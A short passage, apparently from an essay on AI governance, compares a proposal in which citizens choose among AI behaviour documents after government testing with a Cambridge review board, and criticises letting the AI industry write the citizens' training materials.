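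Under Frazier's plan, citizens would choose between finished documents after a government agency had tested how models trained on each one behave. Like the Cambridge board, they could compare options without settling the science themselves. But experts from government and the AI industry would write the citizens' training materials. Sullivan kept advocates off his board because he expected them to try to sway the neutral members. Under Frazier's plan, the AI industry, an interested party, would help teach the citizens before they had heard from anyone else.
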